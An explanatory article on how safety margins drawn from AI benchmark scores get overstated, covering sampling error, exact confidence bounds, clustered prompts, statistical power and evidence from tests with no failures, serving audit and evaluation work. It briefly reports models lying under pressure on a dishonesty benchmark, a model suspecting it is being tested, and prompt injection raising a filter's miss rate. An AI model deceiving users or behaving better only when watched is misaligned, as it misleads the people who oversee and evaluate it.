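# How AI safety margins estimated from benchmarks get overstated, and how audits detect it

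## What a benchmark-based safety margin is

AI developers test their models on benchmarks before release. A benchmark is a set of questions, requests or tasks and a rule for scoring what the model does with them. Some benchmarks measure how often a model produces something harmful, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Others measure skills that would make a malicious user more dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. For both kinds, the developer or a regulator has to decide what score would be too high, and the safety margin is the difference between that limit and the model's score.

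People rely on this safety margin when they decide whether to release a model, how many safeguards to add and how soon to test it again. They can only estimate it from a score on a limited number of prompts, under conditions the developer usually picked. That score can make the model look further from the limit than it is.

### The definition

Write *L* for the limit and *θ* for the model's true value on the measure, meaning the figure that unlimited testing would give over everything the benchmark stands for. The safety margin is then

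*M* = *L* − *θ*

A model counts as unsafe when its true margin, *L* − *θ*, is zero or below, where *L* is the limit and *θ* is the score that unlimited testing would give. Since unlimited testing is impossible, a developer uses an observed score, *θ̂*, and reports *L* − *θ̂* instead. The overstatement is the reported margin minus the true margin, when that difference is positive. If nobody has changed the limit, it cancels out, leaving *θ* − *θ̂*, the amount by which the observed score is too low. A more generous limit makes an error of that size less likely to matter but doesn't reduce it.

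The term "safety margin" comes from engineering, where designers leave room between the load they expect a structure to bear and the load that would break it. In functional safety, engineers express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*). Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that AI thresholds also include "adequate margins of safety", because estimates of both risk and safeguard effectiveness are uncertain.

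The idea has also entered European regulation. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, must apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that margin must allow for later capability gains, for tests that failed to draw out what the model can do, and for users who get around the safeguards. Signatories must also describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office.

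In engineering and in the Code, a "margin" is a buffer that someone decides to leave, whereas *M* is a distance that someone tries to measure. Requiring a buffer of size *b* means requiring that *M* be at least *b*. A developer who overstates *M* may therefore believe the buffer is intact after the model has used it up.

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the risks they track and what they will do about them, seldom use the term "safety margin". One exception is xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in which the company commits to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, but doesn't specify their size.

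### Harm rates and capability scores

The margin takes two forms. In the harm-rate form, *θ* is the share of attempts that produce a harmful output under a stated testing and scoring method, and *L* is the highest rate the developer will tolerate. In the capability form, *θ* is the model's score on a test of some dangerous skill, and *L* is the score at which the skill becomes a serious concern.

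A margin for a real harm rate can be calculated from two xAI documents. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, makes release conditional on a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published the following April, reports a rate of 0.27. The testers put the model in a situation that rewarded lying, asked separately what it believed, and counted a lie when its beliefs were consistent and its answer contradicted them. The reported margin is therefore 0.50 − 0.27, or 23 percentage points. For the earlier Grok 4, which had a rate of 0.43, it would be 7 points. Both margins are measured from a very lenient limit, and because xAI ran a modified version of MASK, the limit and the score may not be on quite the same scale.

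OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" capability threshold for AI self-improvement, which means OpenAI claims a positive margin there. OpenAI treats all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so in those areas it claims no margin below the threshold and relies on safeguards.

Risk managers would want that shift from one form to the other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that if a measure of risk crosses its threshold, a measure of how well the safeguards work must meet a threshold of its own. Capability scores usually serve as the risk measure and harm rates as the safeguard measure. An overstated capability margin understates the risk, and may therefore also lead a developer to conclude that the harm rate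 doesn't need close scrutiny.

A model has a separate safety margin for each test, so a safety margin has no meaning unless the test is named. For example, the Grok 4.20 model card lists a rate of compliance with harmful requests of 0.00 in ordinary chat and 0.30 on AgentHarm, where testers ask the model to carry out explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud.

### How frameworks state their limits

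Calculating the margin by subtraction requires a number for *L*, and most frameworks don't give one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" (quoted by Raman and colleagues). Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of the resulting frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate. The frameworks often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions.

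*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the limits that developers had set for cyberattack skills as of January 2026. A few appear below beside the two xAI frameworks.

| Framework | Limit, in brief | What a tester still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries; dishonesty below 1 in 2 on MASK | The conditions of the test |
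| xAI, June 2026 | Risk tiers with "appropriate safety margins", no figures | The test, the cut-off and the margin |
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | The test and the cut-off |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | The test, the cut-off and a model of harm |
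| Magic, Critical | Among other conditions, an expert attacker's costs for finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure fall at least tenfold | A way of measuring attackers' costs |

Converting any benchmark score into Magic's tenfold figure takes a good deal of argument, even though the figure looks precise. Whenever a limit is stated in words, someone inside the company has to choose which tests represent it and what score would count as reaching it, so a reported capability margin depends on that choice at least as much as on the model.

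Some limits also change over time. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards for all of them at once. The xAI card shows a hint of this, as the company reasons that Grok 4.20 does not exceed "the current frontier" on a hacking benchmark and so does not substantially increase cyber risk. Under such a rule, *L* rises whenever a rival releases a stronger model.

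Human scores are another tempting substitute for a limit, but the same card shows that comparisons with them can be unreliable. xAI writes in the text that Grok 4.20 scores below the human baseline on CloningScenarios, a set of questions about genetic cloning, but its results table lists 0.67 for the model and 0.60 for people. If the human score had been the limit, the model would have been below it according to the text and 7 points above it according to the table.

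Even a numerical limit can be incomplete if it doesn't specify the test conditions. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes xAI for never specifying whether its 1-in-20 limit holds with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The December 2025 wording still leaves that open, and the answer could decide whether a model passes. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter meant to stop restricted biology requests missed 3% of them when testers asked directly, and 20% when they added a prompt injection (text that tries to override the system's instructions). The limit is 5%, so the first rate is 2 points below it and the second is 15 points above it. The model may still refuse a request that the filter misses, so these are not quite answer rates, but they suggest how much the result depends on the test conditions. The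 Grok 4.20 card has no figure for this limit.

### Which errors overstate the margin

Because *θ* is subtracted to get the margin, underestimating *θ* makes the margin look wider than it is. For example, if the person or program judging the outputs misses some harmful ones, the measured harm rate is too low and the model looks safer than it is.

On a test of dangerous capabilities, the worrying mistake is a score that is too low, because it overstates the safety margin. This is easy to miss because people are used to worrying that AI companies inflate their scores. Testers may give the model too little time to think, or poor tools, and so fail to find an ability that a determined attacker would bring out. Researchers call this under-elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the EU Code requires signatories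 to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what a model can do, and to match the means that likely misusers would have. A capability score that is too high understates the margin, which may lead the developer to restrict a model needlessly but not to release a dangerous one.

The same fault can affect the two forms of margin in opposite ways. If test questions were in the training data, a model that memorised the answers to a virology quiz will look more capable than it is, and its margin will look too small. A model that learned to refuse one particular list of harmful requests will have too low a harm rate on that list, and its margin will look too large. A crashed run lowers both the capability score and the harm rate, making both margins look too large, if the scoring program counts an empty output as a failure in the capability test and as harmless in the harm test.

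### Items, runs, scorers and samples

An item is one prompt or task in a benchmark. A run is one attempt by the model at one item. Models usually answer with some randomness, so two runs at the same item can produce different results. The scorer is the person, program or other AI model that decides whether an output counts as harmful or correct. xAI's chat refusal test used several thousand prompts in six languages as items and a separate model as the scorer.

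The benchmark items are a sample from a population, which is all the requests of that kind that users might send. This population is often somewhat hypothetical, because someone wrote the items instead of drawing them at random from real traffic. Formulas for sampling error still assume a random draw.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample of items to the next. For an observed rate *p* over *n* independent items with one run each, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, has 40 tasks according to xAI, and Grok 4.20 solved 53% of them. Under those assumptions, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so two versions of the model that score several points apart could easily rank in the opposite order on a new set of tasks.

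A one-sided upper confidence bound is the highest true rate still compatible with the observed count at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. It is one-sided because the margin is overstated only if the true rate is above the score. Subtracting this bound, instead of the score, from *L* gives a more cautious margin that allows for sampling error. Few benchmarks publish enough information to do this. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-fail rates, and noted that results were usually reported as a single figure with no confidence interval.

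### Two harmful outputs in 520

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 520 harmful prompts, running each once. The scorer marks 2 outputs as harmful, a harm rate of 0.38%. The limit is 1%, so the apparent margin is 0.62 percentage points. The developer reports that the model's harm rate is well under half the limit.

That margin is only a few outputs. The model produced 2 harmful outputs (0.38%), and it would still have passed with 5 (0.96%) but failed with 6 (1.15%). Rounding could hide the 2 harmful outputs entirely, because a card that prints rates to two decimal places, as xAI's does, would show 0.0038 as 0.00.

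If the true harm rate is 0.8%, the true margin is 0.2 points and the developer has overstated it by 0.42 points. If the true rate is 1.3%, the model is over the limit and its result is a false certification, meaning that it passed a test it should have failed.

One is sampling error, the chance variation in which prompts were selected and how the runs turned out. This alone could have a large effect here, because the 95% upper bound for 2 in 520 is about 1.2%, above the limit.

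Luck distorts a result more when the developer picks the best of several. If the developer tested eight versions of the model and published the result for the best one, part of that version's low count is probably luck that a second test would not repeat. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Revision is a change to the items, scoring, analysis or limit after somebody has seen the results. For example, a scorer might find 6 harmful outputs, then reconsider the definition of "harmful" and drop 4. Such changes are common and can be entirely proper. xAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August and five days later corrected the results on MASK, self-harm and two other tests. The changelog entry names the tests but does not give the old figures, so a reader of the revised card cannot tell from it which way the margins moved.

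Leakage occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into the training or tuning data. The model may then reliably refuse these 520 prompts but still answer similar ones.

All of these separate the observed score from the true value under test conditions, which may themselves differ from ordinary use. Real users rephrase requests and persist, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In automated audits of Grok 4.20, xAI found that the model said it suspected a test at a rate of 0.09, and conceded that it might also notice without saying so. Risk also depends on how often users send dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common such requests are in practice, and found that the implied risk of systems with similar scores could differ by an order of magnitude. Running 5,200 prompts instead of 520 would reduce the sampling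 error by about two thirds but would not change that difference in risk.

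## Sampling error in small and clustered tests

Sampling error is the part of an overstated margin that is easiest to calculate, because the developer already has the figures. But the standard method gives inaccurate results for harm rates, which are often close to zero, and for benchmarks whose prompts resemble one another.

### Why the usual error bar fails near zero

For 2 harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is 0.27 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it. This normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve, whatever the individual scores look like. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended it for language-model tests when most of them had no error bars.

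In the running case, the interval goes from −0.15% to 0.92%. A harm rate can't be negative, but the upper end is the more serious problem because it can mislead developers about the safety margin. A one-sided upper bound, which uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, is 0.83%. A developer who subtracts that from the 1% limit will conclude that the model passes with 0.17 percentage points to spare.

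The bell curve fits poorly near zero, because a count can't fall below zero but can easily land well above its average. The standard error also depends on the observed rate, so a count that is low by luck shrinks the error bar as well as the score, and a count of zero reduces the error bar to zero. A model with a true harm rate of exactly 1% would give 2 or fewer harmful outputs in 520 about 11% of the time, and each time the normal bound would put it below the 1% limit. A 95% bound should make that error at most 5% of the time.

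Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all the rates, most of which were far from zero.

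Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the approximation becomes safe, because it depends on the context. For a success rate around 50%, 520 items would be plenty. But by their formula, the interval for 520 items falls below zero whenever the observed rate is under 0.73%, which here means 3 or fewer harmful outputs.

### The exact interval

The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, avoids the bell curve and works directly with the probabilities of each count. To find the upper bound for *k* harmful outputs in *n* prompts, one looks for the true rate *u* at which a count of *k* or lower would occur only 5% of the time:

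Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *u*^*i* (1 − *u*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of *n* prompts. Statistical software solves this by taking the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. For *k* = 2 and *n* = 520, the answer is 1.21%.

Subtracting that upper bound from the limit gives a margin of −0.21 points, compared with the +0.62 the developer reported. The developer has therefore not shown that the model meets the limit. This doesn't show that the model is unsafe, since the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 1.38% and the true rate could be a small fraction of the limit. With 1 harmful output instead of 2, the upper bound would have been 0.91%, which is within the limit.

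Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. They are often wider than necessary because counts are whole numbers, so the error rate can't be exactly 5%. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass this test only with 0 or 1 harmful outputs, which happens 3.4% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues find the method too conservative and prefer either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better near zero, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. The table applies each method to the running case.

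| Method | One-sided 95% upper bound for 2 in 520 | Below the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.83% | Yes |
| Wilson | 1.16% | No |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.20% | No |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.21% | No |

The model passes only under the normal approximation, so the choice among the other three methods hardly matters here. Where it does matter, the exact bound seems better for a safety claim, because a bound that is too low may let an unsafe model through, while one that is slightly too high means the developer has to test more prompts.

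### More runs or more prompts

Running the same 520 prompts ten times is cheaper than writing 4,680 new ones, and it produces an impressive 5,200 results. How much it helps depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose each item has its own probability *x* of a harmful output, and the developer makes *K* runs at each of *n* items. Miller splits the variance of the overall score into two parts:

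Var(*θ̂*) = (Var(*x*) + *V*/*K*) / *n*

Var(*x*) is the variance between items, which arises because some prompts are more dangerous than others. *V* is the average variance between runs of the same item. Running each item *K* times divides *V* by *K* but does not change Var(*x*), because repeating the same 520 prompts does not show how the model would respond to a new one. Only a larger *n* reduces the error from both.

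Miller considers a case where the items' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(*x*) is 1/12 and *V* is 1/6. Running each item twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and running it six times cuts it by five ninths. Unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

Harm rates can vary much more between prompts. Suppose that 2 of the 520 prompts always produce a harmful output and the other 518 never do. Ten runs of each prompt would then give 20 harmful outputs in 5,200. A developer who put those numbers into the Clopper–Pearson formula would get an upper bound of 0.56%, well under the limit. But the test contains no more information than 2 in 520, so the proper upper bound is still 1.21%. If instead every prompt had the same 0.4% chance of a harmful output, the 5,200 runs would be as informative as 5,200 separate prompts,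 and the 0.56% bound would be valid. A single run of each prompt can't distinguish these cases, but a few repeat runs can help. Miller advises averaging the runs for each prompt first, then calculating the standard error across those averages.

Some testers lower the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to eliminate variance between runs. Miller advises against this, partly because it can change the score itself. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Its average score is 2/3 at normal temperature but 3/4 at temperature zero, because it then always gives its likelier answer. In a harm test, this bias can easily make the model look safer than it is. If the model complies with a dangerous request one time in ten, it may refuse that request every time at temperature zero, while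 users at the ordinary setting still sometimes get the harmful answer.

Published results don't always make clear whether they count prompts or runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The card reports that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating the prompts as independent, Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. It mentions that one of the flagged prompts threw the model off in about half of its responses.

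The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses, but Kaur concludes that readers can't recover it from the card. At best, they can estimate a range. If a flag meant at least one harmful response out of five, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all responses. With a 1% limit on harmful responses, the same published result could mean that the model is 0.76 points under the limit or that it is over it.

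### Prompts that come in families

Different prompts can also test nearly the same thing. Benchmark writers often write many variants of a small number of templates, changing the wording or the chemical in question. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse others from the same template, so each extra variant adds less information than an unrelated prompt would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Take a family of *m* items whose scores each have variance *σ*², and let *ρ* be the correlation between two scores in the same family. If *ρ* is 0, the siblings are as good as strangers, and if it is 1, they all give the same result. The variance of the family's total is *mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*², because every ordered pair of siblings contributes *ρσ*². Dividing by *mσ*², the variance for unrelated items, gives

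design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. With families of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide as much information as about 274 independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of 1.9, from 0.27 to 0.37 points. With families of 25, the same correlation would reduce the effective sample size to about 153.

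Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size, 274, into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula needs a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is not a number of trials. She recommends reporting the exact bound on the actual count and a bound from a model that includes the clustering, such as the beta-binomial, in which each family has its own harm rate. For 2 harmful outputs in 52 families of 10, with *ρ* fixed at 0.1, a beta-binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 1.5%. The cautious margin in the running case then falls from −0.2 to −0.5 points.

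The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, and real values vary widely. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which add a term for every pair of related items. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the clustered error was 1.1 times the ordinary one. On DROP, another reading test with about 16 questions per passage, it was three times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. This implies a correlation of nearly 0.3 between translations of the same question, so the test's 2,500 items provide about as much information as 700 independent ones. Multilingual safety tests, such as xAI's refusal test in six languages, could lose information in the same way if they include translations of the same requests.

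Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how clustering affects sampling error by repeatedly drawing tests from large pools of results. One pool came from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from templates, each with many versions that use different names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, so on the ten-template tests they contained the right score only 51% of the time.

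The correlation within those templates was about 0.74. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 within repositories, yet 40 tasks from two of them still gave only as much information as about 26 chosen at random. Neither is a safety benchmark, and Qiu stresses that *ρ* is specific to each pairing of model and benchmark. Variants of one jailbreak template may well be correlated more like the maths problems than like the programming tasks. If the correlation were 0.74 in families of 10, the 520 prompts would give only as much information as about 68 independent ones.

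A developer can't always estimate the correlation from the test itself. One common method, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole families from the results to measure how much the score varies, but it needs a good number of families. In Qiu's experiments, its 95% intervals contained the right score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that Miller's clustered standard errors are also too small when there are few items. Qiu instead takes *ρ* from earlier models' results or a separate pilot and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the maths problems, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%.

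The design effect is an approximation. On its own, it underpredicted how much concentrating the maths test on fewer templates would increase the spread, by 13% to 21%, because the comparison test used a large share of the available templates and so varied less than the formula assumes. The design effect also does not show where a correlation comes from. Qiu got a good fit on MATH-500, which has no templates, by grouping problems by subject and difficulty.

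### Comparing two models

Developers often claim that a new model produces fewer harmful outputs than the old one, most commonly half as many, according to Kaur. Whether a test can support such a claim depends on its power, the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power.

For each of eight evaluation suites, Kaur ran 8,000 simulations of harm counts for a model with a 1% harm rate and another with 0.5%, and recorded how often a standard one-sided test at the 5% level detected the difference. This detection rate, the test's power, was 22.6% for AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests. It was 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 requests, and 59.3% for the largest suite, which has 2,100 items.

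The low figures are less surprising in terms of counts. On 520 prompts the worse model produces about 5 harmful outputs on average and the better one between 2 and 3, so chance alone often closes the gap or reverses it. The number of prompts each model needs for 80% power is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.842 to the 80% power. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, this gives Kaur's figure of about 3,679 prompts per model, seven times the size of AdvBench.

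Low power also weakens claims that a model has not become more harmful. If an update doubled a model's harm rate from 0.5% to 1%, a test with AdvBench's power would miss the change about three times in four. The developer could then truthfully report no significant increase in harm, and might apply the old model's safety margin to the updated model, whose actual margin is half a percentage point smaller.

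Kaur took only the sample sizes from the benchmarks. The harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates, and the results depend heavily on them. At a harm rate of 8%, four of the eight suites would have adequate power to detect a halving of that rate. The formula also treats the two models' results as independent, but developers usually give both models the same prompts. Miller shows that comparing the models prompt by prompt removes the variation they share. In the most favourable case, where every prompt that defeats the new model also defeated the old one, the required sample falls to roughly 1,230 prompts. That is still more than twice the size of AdvBench, and clustering would increase it.

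A benchmark that is too small to compare two models can still be large enough to check one model against a limit, which is an easier task. Kaur's 3,679 is therefore not the right target for a developer who only needs to show that a harm rate is below 1%.

### How often anyone reports the uncertainty

Most benchmark papers contain none of these calculations. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The Oxford Internet Institute explained in *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) that the differences reported in the other papers could be due to chance. The reviewers filtered 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, by keyword and with an AI model, then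 had 29 experts read what remained.

A single reviewer coded most of the papers in the review, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people read. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that safety claims rely on. Even a paper with error bars may not meet the assumption that items were drawn at random, since only 17% of the benchmarks chose any of their items that way.

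Developers' own documents may be worse. In a preliminary look at nine model cards and technical reports from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials. None of the nine described how the trials were related. An outside reader needs both counts to calculate an exact upper bound on the harm rate, and needs to know how the trials were related to judge how far to trust that bound.

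## Rare harms and tests that find no failures

If a model produces no harmful outputs on a benchmark, its observed harm rate is 0% and its reported safety margin equals the limit. The exact method for the upper bound then reduces to a formula simple enough to check on a calculator.

### What zero in 520 rules out

Suppose the model in the running example had given no harmful outputs on its 520 prompts, instead of 2. If its true harm rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, each prompt passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper confidence bound is the rate *u* at which that probability falls to *α*, which is 5% for a 95% bound:

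(1 − *u*)^*n* = *α*, and therefore *u* = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

For 520 prompts, *u* is 0.57%. The cautious margin under the 1% limit is 0.43 percentage points, so this developer, unlike the one with 2 harmful outputs, has shown at 95% confidence that the model meets the limit. But the result is compatible with about 5,700 harmful outputs per million similar requests. At that rate, a service that handles millions of such requests would see thousands of failures of a kind that never appeared in its test.

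The rule of three is a quick approximation of the same bound. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *u*) = ln *α*, and ln(1 − *u*) is close to −*u* when *u* is small, so *u* ≈ −ln *α*/*n*. Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in a 1983 article, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, and warned that a trial with no adverse events doesn't show that the risk is zero. By the same rule, supporting a limit of 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures, a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million.

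This bound covers one kind of harm at a time. If the scorer checks every output for 20 kinds of harm and finds none, the developer may want to claim that all 20 rates are low, but that claim has 20 chances to be wrong. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a simple correction that replaces −ln *α*/*n* with ln(*M*/*α*)/*n* for *M* categories. With 20 categories and 520 prompts, it gives an upper bound of 1.15%. The developer could claim that any one rate, named in advance, is below 1%, but not that all 20 are. Colombi and colleagues also derive tighter bounds by accounting for categories already seen in the sample, but these hardly help a developer who has found no harm in any category.

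The upper bound on the failure rate is higher for each category of harm than for the whole benchmark. If 520 prompts were split evenly among twenty categories, each category would have 26, and finding no failures in 26 prompts gives an upper bound of 11%. The 0.57% bound would apply only to the benchmark's particular mixture of harms.

### How often an unsafe model comes up clean

If the true harm rate *p* is above the limit, (1 − *p*)^*n* is also the probability of false certification, which is the chance that the model passes with no harmful outputs. Kaur calculates this probability for the benchmarks whose statistical power she examined. A model that gives a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59.4% chance of giving none on AdvBench's 520 prompts and a 73.1% chance on StrongREJECT's 313. If the limit were one in 2,000, this unsafe model would pass either benchmark more often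 than not.

Reducing the chance of false certification to 5% at that harm rate takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of Kaur's eight suites has 2,100. At a harm rate of 1%, 298 prompts are enough, and six of the eight suites have at least that many.

A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts. The probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe is a different number, because it also depends on how common unsafe models are among those tested. Suppose half of all tested models have a harm rate of 0.1% and the other half never do harm. Then 37% of the models with a clean result would be harmful. If only one in ten tested models were harmful, the share would be about 6%.

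### The evidential ceiling

Kaur deals with this by working in odds. She defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds of elevated versus acceptable risk, under a fixed testing budget. For a clean result, the calculation starts with two hypotheses: the model has either an elevated harm rate *p* or an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly uses *r* = 0.5, which makes the acceptable rate half the elevated one.

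The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clean result is under each hypothesis:

Λ = ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*))^*n*

Multiplying the original odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds. If 520 prompts produce no failures and the two possible harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. Somebody who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%.

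Now suppose a regulator wants a clean result to multiply the odds by *τ* or less. A *τ* of 0.1, for example, means cutting them at least tenfold. For small harm rates, ln Λ is approximately −*np*(1 − *r*), so the number of prompts required is

*n* ≈ −ln *τ* / (*p*(1 − *r*))

If *r* is zero, meaning the alternative is a perfectly safe model, and *τ* is 0.05, this becomes the rule of three. If *r* is 0.5, it takes twice as many prompts, because a model with half the risky model's harm rate is harder to tell apart from it than a perfectly safe model is.

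Finally, fix the largest affordable number of independent prompts, *N*, and solve for the harm rate:

*p*min ≈ −ln *τ* / (*N*(1 − *r*))

If the elevated rate is below *p*min, no benchmark within the budget can supply the required evidence, even if every output is clean. With 100,000 prompts and *r* = 0.5, a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, falls below *p*min, because nobody has good estimates of those rates. If a category does, she thinks developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

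The choice of *τ* depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, *τ* should be 0.01. The table compares that standard with a 5% chance of false certification.

| Elevated harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Clean prompts for 5% false certification | Clean prompts to cut the odds 100-fold, *r* = 0.5 |
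|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 300 | 914 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | about 3,000 | 9,203 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | about 30,000 | 92,096 |

The top row gives the constructive half of Kaur's argument, that AdvBench can provide quite strong evidence about a common harm. She thinks critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have overcorrected. At a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds and about 457 cut them tenfold. By the same formula, 520 would cut them nearly fourteenfold.

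Kaur adds that a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence, at this harm rate, as a single observed harm. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, which makes the comparison less striking. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520, so seeing only one is also reassuring. She notes that one harmful output is evidence of elevated risk only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, and that it outweighs a clean result only when that rate is below about 0.13%.

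The original running case looks better when judged by a likelihood ratio than by an upper bound. Two harmful outputs in 520 give a likelihood ratio of 0.29 for a rate of 1% relative to 0.5%, which multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 3.4. The developer has moderate evidence that the model's rate is nearer 0.5% than 1%, but still can't exclude 1% at 95% confidence.

A developer who can't run more prompts can look for a more informative test. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the probabilities that a whole procedure, such as a week of attacks by a skilled tester, elicits harm from a risky model and from an acceptable one. If those probabilities were 90% and 10%, one campaign that elicited no harm would be as informative as roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful response on a benchmark with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If both were 90%, a campaign that elicited no harm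 would be no evidence of which kind of model was tested. These numbers are illustrative, and estimating real ones requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

When a tester adapts each prompt to the last answer, the prompts aren't independent attempts, so the whole campaign has to count as one trial. Counting a hundred such prompts as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

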